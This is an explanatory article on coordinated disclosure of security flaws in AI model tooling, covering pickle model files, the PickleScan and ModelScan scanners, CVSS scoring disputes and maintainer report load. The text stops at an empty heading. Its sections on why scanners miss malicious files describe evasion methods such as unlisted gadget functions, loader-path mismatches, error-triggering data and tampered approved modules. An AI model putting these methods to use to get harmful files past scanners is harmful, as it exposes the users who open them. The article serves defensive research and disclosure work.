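# Disclosure timelines for security weaknesses in AI model tooling

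## AI model tooling and the path from a private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security weakness privately to the people who can fix it, then publishing it later on an agreed or announced date. The practice developed for ordinary software and now also covers the programs that store, check, load and run AI models.

In June 2025, researchers at the software company JFrog found three gaps in PickleScan, each a kind of harmful model file that the scanner passed as safe. PickleScan is an open-source tool that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, uses to check uploads. Telling the public at once would have alerted attackers on the same day as defenders, but if the researchers told only PickleScan's maintainers, everyone else would keep trusting a check that did not work. According to the timeline in JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), the researchers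 reported the gaps to the maintainers on 29 June, and the maintainers released a fix on 2 September. JFrog published its account on 2 December, 156 days after the report.

### From stored file to running model

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. They pass from the developer to the user through a chain of software: a file format, a hub, a scanner, a loader, serving software, and the packages that all of these depend on. A weakness can occur in any of them, and its location determines who can fix it.

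Most of these cases centre on pickle, Python's own format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python reads in order, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. Most of the instructions rebuild plain data, for example by creating a list and putting numbers in it. Because pickle has to rebuild almost any kind of object, it also has instructions that fetch a function already installed on the computer and call it with values from the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the security-sensitive instructions into imports, invocations and alterations of existing objects. An attacker can use them to make Python run a command the attacker has chosen. The command runs while Python is still assembling the model, so the victim only has to open the file. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

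Safer formats contain no instructions for the loader to execute. A Safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the model's arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. An attacker could still exploit a programming error in the loader, but would have to find one first, whereas pickle allows code execution by design. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team on using it inside PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

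Pickle is still in use, however. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month. An earlier study, *PickleBall* (2025), reported more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads across all repositories containing pickle models. That figure probably overstates the exposure, since a repository can hold the same model in several formats and a download does not show which file the user opened. Even so, many people still depend on protections other than the format itself.

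The first such protection is the model hub, the site where people upload and download models. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program over every uploaded file, lists the functions that each pickle file would import, and highlights suspicious ones. It also displays results from outside scanners, including those from JFrog and Protect AI. These scanners read a file without running it. Hugging Face warns that its own scan is not foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user.

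The loader, the code that turns the stored file into a working model, comes next. PyTorch's loading function used to pass pickle files to Python's pickle module by default. In version 2.6, the developers made a restricted mode the default, as they announced in PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*. This mode permits only functions on a fixed list, which stops 15% of the pickle repositories on Hugging Face from loading, according to *PickleBall*. Users of those models have a reason to turn the protection off and rely on a scanner instead. The restricted mode also has flaws. OSV's advisory *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (January 2026) describes a crafted model file that could corrupt the computer's memory even with the restriction switched on.

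Serving software such as vLLM, which keeps a loaded model running and answers requests to it, inherits the weaknesses of the packages it depends on. After a report that a malicious model could run code on a vLLM server, vLLM's maintainers changed their program to use PyTorch's restricted mode. That mode was itself defective in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, so, according to vLLM's advisory *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, servers with an older PyTorch remained vulnerable. The vLLM maintainers could not remove the weakness by editing their own code, and a researcher who had reported it only to them would have reached only some of the people needed to fix it.

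### Which problems count as flaws

Pickle can run code by design, so a harmful pickle file does not by itself reveal a software defect. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, describes models as programs, equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code, and does not count the consequences as a vulnerability in PyTorch.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged, and Hugging Face quickly removed them, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. Removal dealt with those two files, but only a change to the scanner could make it recognise others like them.

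For disclosure purposes, a tool has a flaw when it fails to provide a protection it offers, as when a scanner passes a harmful file or a restricted loader runs code anyway. US law fits this reading well. The definition on the *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covers any software attribute that could help someone defeat a security control, and a scanner is a security control. CISA lists open-source software and AI among the technologies for which it coordinates disclosures.

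In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer meant it to refuse. The disclosure process described here may not suit jailbreaks, because it assumes that there is faulty code to correct and that a repaired version of the package exists or can be made. A jailbreak relies on behaviour that comes from the model's training, which may not be fixable in that way.

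### The steps and the people who take them

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases for decades, divides the work among a finder, a reporter, a vendor, a coordinator and a deployer. The finder and the reporter are often the same person. For open-source tools, the vendor is the maintainer, who may be an unpaid volunteer. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved asks repeatedly: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and no one else to inform.

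The researcher first reports the weakness privately to the maintainer. If the researcher cannot reach the maintainer, or the weakness affects many products, the researcher can go to a coordinator. This is a third party, such as CERT/CC or CISA, that passes reports on and helps the parties agree on a publication date. The disclosure window runs from the first private report to the planned publication, whether or not a fix exists. People who learn of the weakness during this window are normally under an embargo, a promise to keep it private until the set date.

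The maintainer then acknowledges the report. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA and four partner agencies, including the national cybersecurity centres of Britain and the Netherlands, suggest doing so within two to three business days. They also advise against using the ordinary customer-support channel for reports, because staff may overlook a report or accidentally leak it. Their advice is mainly for software companies, and they concede that expectations differ for open-source maintainers.

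After acknowledging a report, the maintainer still has to confirm the flaw before accepting it, usually by reproducing it. Some reports are too vague to confirm or describe a problem already known. The development team then has to prioritize the valid reports, since it rarely has time to deal with each one as it arrives. When work on the fix begins, CISA and its partners recommend searching the rest of the code for the same kind of mistake and sending a draft fix to the researcher, who can test whether it fixes the flaw.

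The flaw receives a CVE, a shared public identifier for the vulnerability, before or at publication. CVE Numbering Authorities issue these identifiers, and larger suppliers are often authorities for their own products. CISA is an authority of last resort. The maintainer also writes an advisory, a public notice of the weakness. A good one names the affected versions, the cause, the severity, the remedy and any known attacks, and credits the researcher if they agree.

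Publication protects people only after users install the fix. CERT/CC calls those who must install it deployers, and the time they take is the patch gap. In model tooling, many people can depend on one deployer. When PickleScan's maintainers release a new version, visitors to a hub that scans with PickleScan benefit only after the hub adopts it, and they cannot update the hub's scanner themselves.

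### Severity scores

Advisories usually give severity as a number from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In its current versions, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or above critical, according to the US National Vulnerability Database, or NVD. The base score reflects factors including whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether they need an account, and how much damage follows. The January 2026 flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader scored 8.8. An attacker needs no account to exploit it and can do heavy damage, but a user must first load the file. The three gaps JFrog found in PickleScan each scored 9.3.

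CVSS base scores measure severity, not risk, as FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that publishes CVSS, stresses in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). A scanner gap harms someone only if an attacker uploads a file that exploits it and a victim then opens that file without other protection. A score of 9.3 describes how bad the result could be, not how often this happens, so the score alone is not enough to decide how quickly a researcher should publish.

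### From secrecy to coordination

Disagreement about when to publish security flaws is much older than AI models. In the early 1990s, details of flaws circulated mainly on closed mailing lists. Bugtraq, a list founded in 1993, made them available to anyone, and the movement around it took the name full disclosure. Jeremy Rauch presented the movement's case in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999). Rauch argued that telling only the vendor about a flaw rests on the assumption that the honest finder found it first, when attackers had often already had it for months. Attack code also tended to surface between the report and the fix.

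Rauch helped found the company that ran Bugtraq, so was hardly a neutral witness, and the essay offers examples rather than counts. Rauch also conceded that published attack code can do major damage, and that it is hard to know what would have happened if a given flaw had stayed private. The camps were also closer than their names suggest, since Bugtraq encouraged its contributors to notify vendors first, and many did.

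In 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed the middle course as an internet standard, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The draft expired without becoming a standard, but the term "responsible disclosure" caught on, and vendors came to use it in a sense that favoured them. Katie Moussouris wrote in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that most vendors took it to mean that the finder tells only the vendor until the vendor issues a patch. Under that definition, even a slow vendor decides when the weakness is made public, and a finder who publishes before the patch is irresponsible.

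Moussouris was explaining the background to Microsoft's decision to replace "responsible" with "coordinated", which Matt Thomlinson, a general manager there, announced the same day. The post quoted Wysopal, who by then thought "responsible" was too loaded. The new policy kept the private report and the preference for publishing together with a fix, but it added an exception that allowed details to come out before the patch if attackers were already using the flaw. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a similar reason for preferring the newer word. Vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, finders call it irresponsible to patch slowly, and the word "responsible" doesn't settle which of them is right. PyTorch's security policy still uses the older term, and it appears once in the 2026 guide by CISA and its partners.

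### Whose interests pull which way

The change of vocabulary did not resolve the conflict between secrecy and publication. While a weakness stays secret, people who use the tool run a risk they do not know about. At any time, a second party may independently find the same weakness, which is called rediscovery, and use it in an attack. Publication helps users only if they act on it, and it makes those who have not yet installed a fix, or have none to install, easier targets.

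Researchers can try to serve both groups by publishing enough for users to protect themselves while holding back the technical details. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes this as limited disclosure. A vendor with a customer list can also warn its customers privately. Open-source projects mostly can't, because anyone can download the code and nobody keeps a complete list of who has. A warning that reaches all users of PickleScan or vLLM will also reach attackers.

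Each report takes maintainers' time away from other work. The number of reports is growing, and in July 2026 the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described maintainers as overwhelmed by disclosure at the scale AI makes possible. Researchers want credit, which also has commercial value for companies. JFrog's article on PickleScan, for example, thanks the tool's inventor for a timely fix and also recommends JFrog's own scanning products. A long embargo delays that credit, and a silent fix, which a maintainer releases without mentioning the flaw, can prevent it altogether. Users also benefit when the maintainer discloses the flaw, because they are far more likely to install an update if they know it closes a security hole.

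## Why model scanners miss malicious files

A model scanner has to check a file before anyone opens it. Most scanners, including PickleScan, are static, meaning they read the pickle instructions without running them. A static scanner first finds the pickle data, which may be in an archive with other files, and decodes the instructions one by one. It then collects the names of the functions and modules that the instructions would import, compares them with a list, and reports the result. It usually doesn't try to work out what an imported function would do.

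### Blocklists and allowlists

PickleScan and ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, use a blocklist, a list of imports known to be dangerous. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags every import not on it. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan uses both and leaves users to judge any import on neither list. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, doubt that this helps much. Harmless models often import unlisted functions, so users who see many false warnings may stop reading them. A dangerous function can also have an innocent-looking name.

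JFrog argues that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off, and it prefers a well-maintained blocklist. The company sells blocklist-based scanning, but others have observed the same problem with allowlists. *PickleBall* reports that the maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, disable PyTorch's restricted mode so that their models will load. Liu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit does the same. Neither case shows that a blocklist would stop more attacks.

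### Dynamic scanners and restricted loaders

A dynamic scanner loads the model, preferably in an isolated environment, and records what happens. ModelTracer, a research tool, records the requests that the loading program makes to the operating system, such as starting another program or opening a network connection, and checks them against its own blocklist. It can therefore catch a harmful function with an unfamiliar name if the function makes a request on that list. However, dynamic scanning takes more computing power, and harmful code may detect the test environment and do nothing there. The blocklist can also be incomplete. ModelTracer does not treat reading a file as suspicious, so it misses models that only read private data.

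A restricted loader, such as PyTorch's restricted mode, applies an allowlist while a model loads. PyTorch has one default list for all models, whereas PickleBall, a loader from the paper of that name, creates a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions the library's models need. This analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing the list increased loading time by a median of 1.75%.

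*PickleBall* compared all these approaches on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries.

| Tool | Design | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 |

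The restricted loaders stopped every attack but also rejected many legitimate models. All 95 models that PyTorch's loader rejected came from four of the 16 libraries, so some users would never notice the restriction and others could not work with it.

The test probably overstates how well the scanners work. Of its 84 malicious files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where earlier scanners had already found them, and the researchers made the other two. Apart from those two, the test could not include a file that no scanner had ever caught. To get PickleBall's result, the researchers also edited the source code of five libraries by hand so that their analysis could read it. They leave open whether an attacker could combine permitted functions to do harm.

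### How a harmful file passes

The simplest gap is a missing entry in a blocklist. Python has only a few functions that directly run arbitrary commands, but many ordinary functions pass the values they receive to one of those few, and an attacker can import the ordinary function instead. Liu and colleagues searched for such functions, known as gadgets, in Python's standard library and three packages that AI software commonly uses. Their program traced how data moved through the code, and a language model then wrote test files to check which functions an attacker could exploit. With some manual work, they found 133 gadgets, 68 of which could run arbitrary code.

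The researchers tried the gadgets on PickleScan, ModelScan and the online scanners of Hugging Face and Protect AI. Protect AI's online scanner missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. Hugging Face's scanner shows users the imports, but the researchers counted a gadget as missed if the scanner did not identify it as dangerous. Because the researchers deliberately looked for functions outside the familiar dangerous ones, these rates do not measure what share of the malicious files in circulation gets through.

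A scanner with a complete blocklist can also miss harmful instructions if it reads the file differently from the loader. AI libraries accept compressed files, archives and nested archives, and some still open formats that they no longer produce. JFrog points out that PickleScan works only if it interprets each file exactly as PyTorch would. In one of the three gaps JFrog reported, the two programs used different methods to identify the file type. The software company Sonatype reported another such gap in 2025, in which PickleScan skipped files that PyTorch could open.

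Liu and colleagues found 22 loading paths, or ways for a file to reach the pickle loader, across five AI and data libraries. To test four scanners' coverage of these paths, they put an easily recognisable harmful instruction into a file for each one, so a miss would point to a problem with the path and not with the blocklist. All four scanners missed the instruction on 19 paths, and even the best one only partly handled the other three.

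A scanner may stop with an error when it meets damaged or unusual data, and a system that looks only for positive detections will then treat the file as clean. Liu and colleagues identified nine errors that an attacker could trigger, seven of which defeated all four scanners. JFrog found a similar problem in PickleScan, which stopped at a defect that PyTorch ignores. The company advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule covers errors that nobody has reported yet, but it also removes some harmless models with damaged files.

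Allowlists have a different weakness, because they usually check a module's name but not its contents. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested an attack in which the victim's computer contains a tampered copy of an approved module. The model file imports only approved names, but the harmful code runs from the tampered copy.

### What the 63% evasion rate means

Pradhan and colleagues made 3,000 harmful files by modifying 1,000 harmless models in three ways. One version depended on a tampered module, and the other two used outside code that wasn't on any blocklist. The researchers ran five open-source tools on these files and on 3,000 popular harmless models.

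| Tool | Tampered-module files detected (of 1,000) | Other harmful files detected (of 2,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 39 | 2,000 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 821 | 1,860 | 0 |

Across the five tools, the tampered-module files escaped detection in 63% of the tests, compared with 42% and 41% for the other two versions, but results varied widely by tool. PickleScan and ModelScan missed all of the tampered-module files. Fickling caught them all but also flagged 94% of the harmless models, which would make its warnings hard to use. PyTorch's loader detected 39 files only because it rejected an unrelated feature in them, and it detected none after the researchers adjusted the attack.

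The strongest attack works only if the victim first installs the tampered package. Sonatype notes in an advisory on PickleScan that installing a package can run an attacker's code, so the victim may already have lost control of the computer. Attackers could hide the request to install the package among a model's normal installation instructions, but Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 package lists of the usual kind in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face.

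The researchers also uploaded sample files to four hubs. On Hugging Face, the tampered-module attack passed all five scanners, which brings the number of scanners in the study to ten. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan marked the other two kinds of file as suspicious. OpenCSG's scanner did not process the files, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner designed for models. The claim that the attack evades four hubs is therefore accurate, but only Hugging Face checked the files.

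As a defence, Pradhan and colleagues added a check that Python's built-in modules come from the folder where Python is installed. With this check, PyTorch's restricted mode detected all 3,000 harmful files, up from 2,039, and its false alarms stayed at 54. Its F1 score, which combines missed files and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.80 to 0.99.

The same check was less useful for Fickling. The researchers first added PyTorch's approved imports to Fickling's allowlist, which reduced false alarms from 2,834 to 2,374 but made Fickling miss every tampered-module file. The location check restored those detections, but Fickling's F1 score rose only from 0.68 to 0.72, and it still flagged 79% of the harmless models. Both results come from testing the check against the attack it was written to stop, so they do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knew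 about it.

### Why one fix is not enough

PickleScan's maintainers fixed the blocklist gap that Sonatype reported by adding the missing name to the list, and they added more names in the next version. This stopped the reported attack but did not block other functions with the same effect.

Pradhan and colleagues later tested ModelScan and PickleScan 0.0.32, the version after the one that fixed JFrog's three gaps. PickleScan recognised only seven of 57 gadget files from the study by Liu and colleagues, and ModelScan recognised none. PickleScan caught all five test files for an older trick that its maintainers had dealt with after disclosure. Both scanners recognised 84 of 85 files in an older collection of malicious models from Hugging Face. Disclosure had helped against known attacks, but it had not made the blocklist much better at recognising new ones.

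More advisories followed. OSV's *GHSA-3329-ghmp-jmv5* (2025) concerns a function that is also among the 133 gadgets. GitLab's *GHSA-9m3x-qqw2-h32h* (2026) describes a dangerous call that PickleScan missed because the attacker had lightly disguised it. A researcher who reports a single missing name can expect a quick fix, but the maintainer may soon receive a nearly identical report. Reporting the whole class gives the maintainer a reason to change the design, which is harder because a stricter design would reject more legitimate models.

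Some weaknesses also involve the loader, whose maintainers may not want to change it. Liu and colleagues reported several loading paths to the libraries concerned. The Keras team closed one. The team behind TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, considered another an intentional feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in NeMo and postponed a decision on another for a year, because removing that path would have made the program unusable. Scanners will have to cover the paths that remain.

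Fixing a scanner does not correct its earlier results. A file that passed an earlier version of PickleScan keeps its "safe" result until someone scans it again, and a user who has already downloaded the file may never see the new result. JFrog tells PickleScan users to install the fixed version and add other protections, but does not tell them to rescan models they have already accepted. Advisories about scanner flaws should tell users to rescan those models.

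Disclosing a gap in a scanner informs attackers, but it also lets users who trusted a "safe" label protect themselves before a fix exists. For example, they can stop loading pickle files from strangers or ask for the model in Safetensors format.

### Whether a scanner gap is a vulnerability

One can reasonably argue that not every gap in a scanner is a vulnerability. The scanner does not run the harmful code, and Hugging Face warns that its scan can miss things. No blocklist can be complete, so researchers could keep reporting missing entries almost indefinitely. Similarly, an antivirus program that doesn't recognise a new virus is out of date but not necessarily defective.

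The comparison works best for missing names. It does not work well for a scanner that misreads a file or treats an unfinished scan as a pass, because maintainers can correct those programming errors without predicting what attackers will try next.

The organisations that catalogue vulnerabilities accept both kinds of gap, and both of these gaps have CVE identifiers. Sonatype classified the missing name in PickleScan under the entry for incomplete lists of disallowed inputs in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of types of software flaw. JFrog filed its file-type gap as improper input validation, according to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. An identifier is useful even for a missing name, because users need to know which version of the scanner fixes the gap. However, a long list of CVEs for one scanner may mean only that many people have examined it.

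### How similar gaps scored 5.3 and 9.3

Under CVSS 4.0, Sonatype rated its missing-name gap 5.3 (medium), while JFrog rated each of its three gaps 9.3 (critical). Both companies agreed that an attacker could act over a network, would face no special difficulty and would need no account. Their scores differ because they made different assumptions about the victim's involvement and the damage.

Sonatype and JFrog in effect scored different stages of the same kind of attack. Sonatype assumed that a user had to play a passive part, such as opening the file, and that the attacker could alter only a little data, which describes a scanner that gives a wrong answer. JFrog assumed that no user was involved and that the attacker could read data, change it and disable the system, which describes the computer on which the harmful model runs.

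JFrog's assumption about the user is hard to defend in general. JFrog wrote, in a description that GCVE reproduces, that a victim or an automated system must load the file. An automated system might do so without human involvement, but a person who downloads and opens a model is clearly involved. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, later scored JFrog's file-type gap at 7.8 under the older CVSS 3.1. NIST also assumed severe damage, but it assumed that the user must take part and classed the attack as local rather than network-based.

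The gap Sonatype reported received a very different score under the older scoring system. *CVE-2025-1716* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it at 9.8. GitLab gives the assumptions behind that score, which are much closer to JFrog's than to Sonatype's.

| Gap in PickleScan | Score | CVSS version | User involved? | Assumed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing name, scored by Sonatype | 5.3 | 4.0 | Passively | Low, integrity only |
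| Missing name, as listed by GitLab | 9.8 | 3.1 | No | High in all respects |
| File-type gap, scored by JFrog | 9.3 | 4.0 | No | High in all respects |
| File-type gap, scored by NIST | 7.8 | 3.1 | Yes | High in all respects |

JFrog's gap looks far worse than Sonatype's under CVSS 4.0 but far less severe under CVSS 3.1. The technical differences between the gaps cannot explain this reversal. CISA's separate assessments, also recorded by GCVE, describe the technical impact of both as "partial".

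CVSS 4.0 has separate fields for damage to systems other than the vulnerable one. These fields seem to suit a model that passes a hub's scanner and then harms a user's computer, but Sonatype and JFrog both entered no damage in them. Sonatype left the harm to the user's computer out of its score, and JFrog counted it as harm to the scanner.

Later scores for PickleScan gaps are no more consistent. OSV's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) scores another missing name at 8.8, and OSV's *GHSA-6556-fwc2-fg2p* (2025) scores one more at 6.7. In a June 2026 entry, CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, assumes a serious loss of integrity but no other damage.

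OSV lists a score of 7.4 for the advisory on the function that also appears among the 133 gadgets. This advisory has the most convincing assumptions, a passive user and severe damage, as when someone trusts the scanner, opens the model and loses control of the computer. The score is somewhat lower than it would otherwise be because only demonstration attacks were known.

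## How maintainers receive, check and fix reports

A report first has to reach someone who can act on it. Software companies can publish their security contact in a security.txt file at a standard address on their website. The July 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends this file so that researchers don't have to guess whom to contact, as *Policy Pulse* explains. Open-source projects usually keep a similar file, SECURITY.md, next to their code. It can also define what the project counts as a vulnerability, as PyTorch's does.

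Projects on GitHub can also switch on private reporting, which gives researchers a form that only the maintainers can read. The maintainers can then turn the report into a draft advisory, fix the flaw in a private copy of the code, request a CVE and publish the advisory. If the researcher opens a public issue instead, attackers can read about the flaw as soon as the maintainers can.

### Confirming or disputing a flaw

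Reproducing the problem is only part of confirming it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, lists other questions a maintainer has to answer, including whether the problem is only an ordinary bug, whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether someone has already found the problem, and whether it lies outside what the project promises to protect. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), published by CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, gives an example of the last. If a program already needs full administrator rights to run, a report that it can perform an administrator's actions does not describe a vulnerability, but the maintainer may still need hours or days to establish that.

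A maintainer who disagrees with a report normally explains why, and the researcher can reply with a better demonstration, accept a lower severity or withdraw the report.

### What a usable report contains

A maintainer can check a report much faster if it includes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw exists and can do harm. Huntr, a platform that paid researchers to find flaws in open-source AI software, asked for a proof of concept that works in realistic conditions. In its *Participation Guidelines*, it also asked researchers to be concise and to state exactly how they had set up the program.

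AI tools have made the last request harder to enforce. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* describes reports as long as a blog post, with more than five headings. Such reports take longer to assess, whether they are correct or not. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) advises people who find flaws with AI to send a proof of concept and a suggested patch, and warns that AI tools tend to exaggerate severity.

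A report about a scanner gap should also name the scanner and loader versions, because a maintainer who tests another combination may not see the problem.

### FLARE-AI, a common format for AI flaws

A researcher whose finding affects several AI developers may have to fill in a different form for each. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and databases of AI incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the researcher had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

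After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, the researchers built a single open-source form, FLARE-AI. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. The reporter must fill in six fields: who is reporting, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Optional fields, including the steps for reproducing the flaw, bring the total to as many as 30.

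The form produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that other programs can read and sort. The reporter can download the file or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses.

FLARE-AI would help most with a problem such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots. It would help less with model tooling, because Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, and PickleScan's maintainers can already receive a complete report through GitHub. The form's short required section is a compromise between researchers, who wanted a simple form, and recipients, who wanted a thorough one. As a result, a FLARE-AI report can be complete without the reproduction steps a maintainer needs. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more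 reports or faster handling. If it makes reporting easier, it may also bring maintainers more poor reports.

### Huntr closes its open-source programme

Huntr acted as a go-between for researchers and maintainers. It kept each new report private and invited the maintainer to confirm or reject it. If the maintainer did not respond, Huntr's staff decided within 45 days. Huntr paid the researcher for a confirmed flaw and the maintainer for fixing it. By default, it published the report 90 days after submission.

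The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Huntr in July 2025. Huntr has since turned to competitions in which researchers attack AI systems in environments that Huntr controls. It said in its announcement that a major reason for the change was the burden that checking reports puts on open-source maintainers. Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and froze the programme on 31 July, which left 31 days to work through the queue.

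Huntr said that reports still unprocessed on 31 July would stay strictly private and earn no bounty. This keeps the details from attackers, but it does not fix the flaws, and it cancels the publication that would have warned users. Researchers and maintainers could rely on access to their old reports only until 30 August. Huntr advised them to save copies and recommended that maintainers move to GitHub's private advisories. A researcher with an unprocessed report therefore had to contact the maintainer again some other way.

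The programme for model file formats stayed open, although Huntr plans to turn it into a competition later. Huntr offers up to $1,500 for a flaw involving pickle and up to $3,000 for flaws in other formats, according to its page *Submit a Model Format vulnerability*. It aims to review these reports within 45 days but does not commit to a CVE or a publication date, so it could pay for a flaw without users ever learning about it.

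### Why Apache stopped accepting Huntr's reports

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects, no longer accepts reports through Huntr. Its notice, *huntr.com discontinued*, is undated, so it is unclear whether Apache made this decision before Huntr's own closure. Apache had made no promises about reports that bypassed its official process, but it used to look at them periodically as a courtesy. Then, Apache writes, "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most of the reports Apache receives by any route now involve a language model, but it found those from Huntr especially careless. Huntr also lacked a good interface for managing the reports with Apache's own software. Apache says it told Huntr about the problem and received no reply.

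Researchers can still check their finding against the relevant Apache project's security model and submit it through the official channel, but Apache pays no bounty.

Apache gives no figures, and it suggests the spread of AI tools and the closure of other bounty programmes only as possible causes. Its complaint is still plausible, because a bounty gives researchers a reason to submit doubtful reports that maintainers then have to check. Huntr paid maintainers for fixing flaws but not for rejecting bad reports, so its payments did not solve this problem.

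### How many AI-found flaws maintainers receive and fix

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes unusually detailed figures on this load. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to look for security flaws, and it also searches open-source software itself. Its public dashboard shows how many flaws it has found and reported, and a ledger lists individual findings (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the published flaws are in general software such as Wireshark and LibreOffice, so the figures describe the pressure on open-source maintainers generally, not only on those who maintain model tooling.

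While a flaw is private, its ledger entry contains a hash, a code calculated from the details of the finding. The hash does not reveal the details. Once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that they match the original entry.

News reports based on the ledger and dashboard of 2 November 2026 gave very different counts of fixed flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, used VulnCheck's count of 4,866 reported flaws and 217 fixed ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave 5,087 reported and 629 fixed. The 18,000 issues in its headline were in Anthropic's own systems and are separate from these counts.

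| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37,966 | Possible flaws found by Claude, before any checking |
| 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have checked |
| 6,009 | Findings that those firms confirmed |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers of 680 projects |
| 4,866 | Ledger entries marked as reported but not as fixed |
| 629 | Reported findings for which maintainers have released a fix |
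| 217 | Ledger entries marked as fixed |

VulnCheck's count of 4,866 reported flaws leaves out the 217 entries marked as fixed. Adding them gives 5,083, four fewer than Anthropic's total.

The counts of fixes, 629 and 217, differ more. The German website KIberblick found in *Glasswing* (2026) that the 629 include the 217. Anthropic names the affected project only when the disclosure window closes, and Garrity could already sort September's fixed entries by project. Anthropic has therefore probably made the 217 fixed flaws public and kept the other 412 private.

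This difference changes the apparent trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. Over the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. VulnCheck's figure seems to reflect how slowly Anthropic publishes entries more than how slowly maintainers work.

Maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so VulnCheck's comparison of fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws is also misleading. They had fixed about 12% of the findings they had received, which is still a small share, and the backlog is growing. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to the dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Reported findings without a known fix rose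 from 1,499 to 4,458 in a little over five months, although some of these reports are recent and some are probably wrong.

Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, although VulnCheck takes the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Anthropic discovered many of these repeats only after sending them to maintainers. In October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. The November dashboard showed 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

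### Whether human review helps

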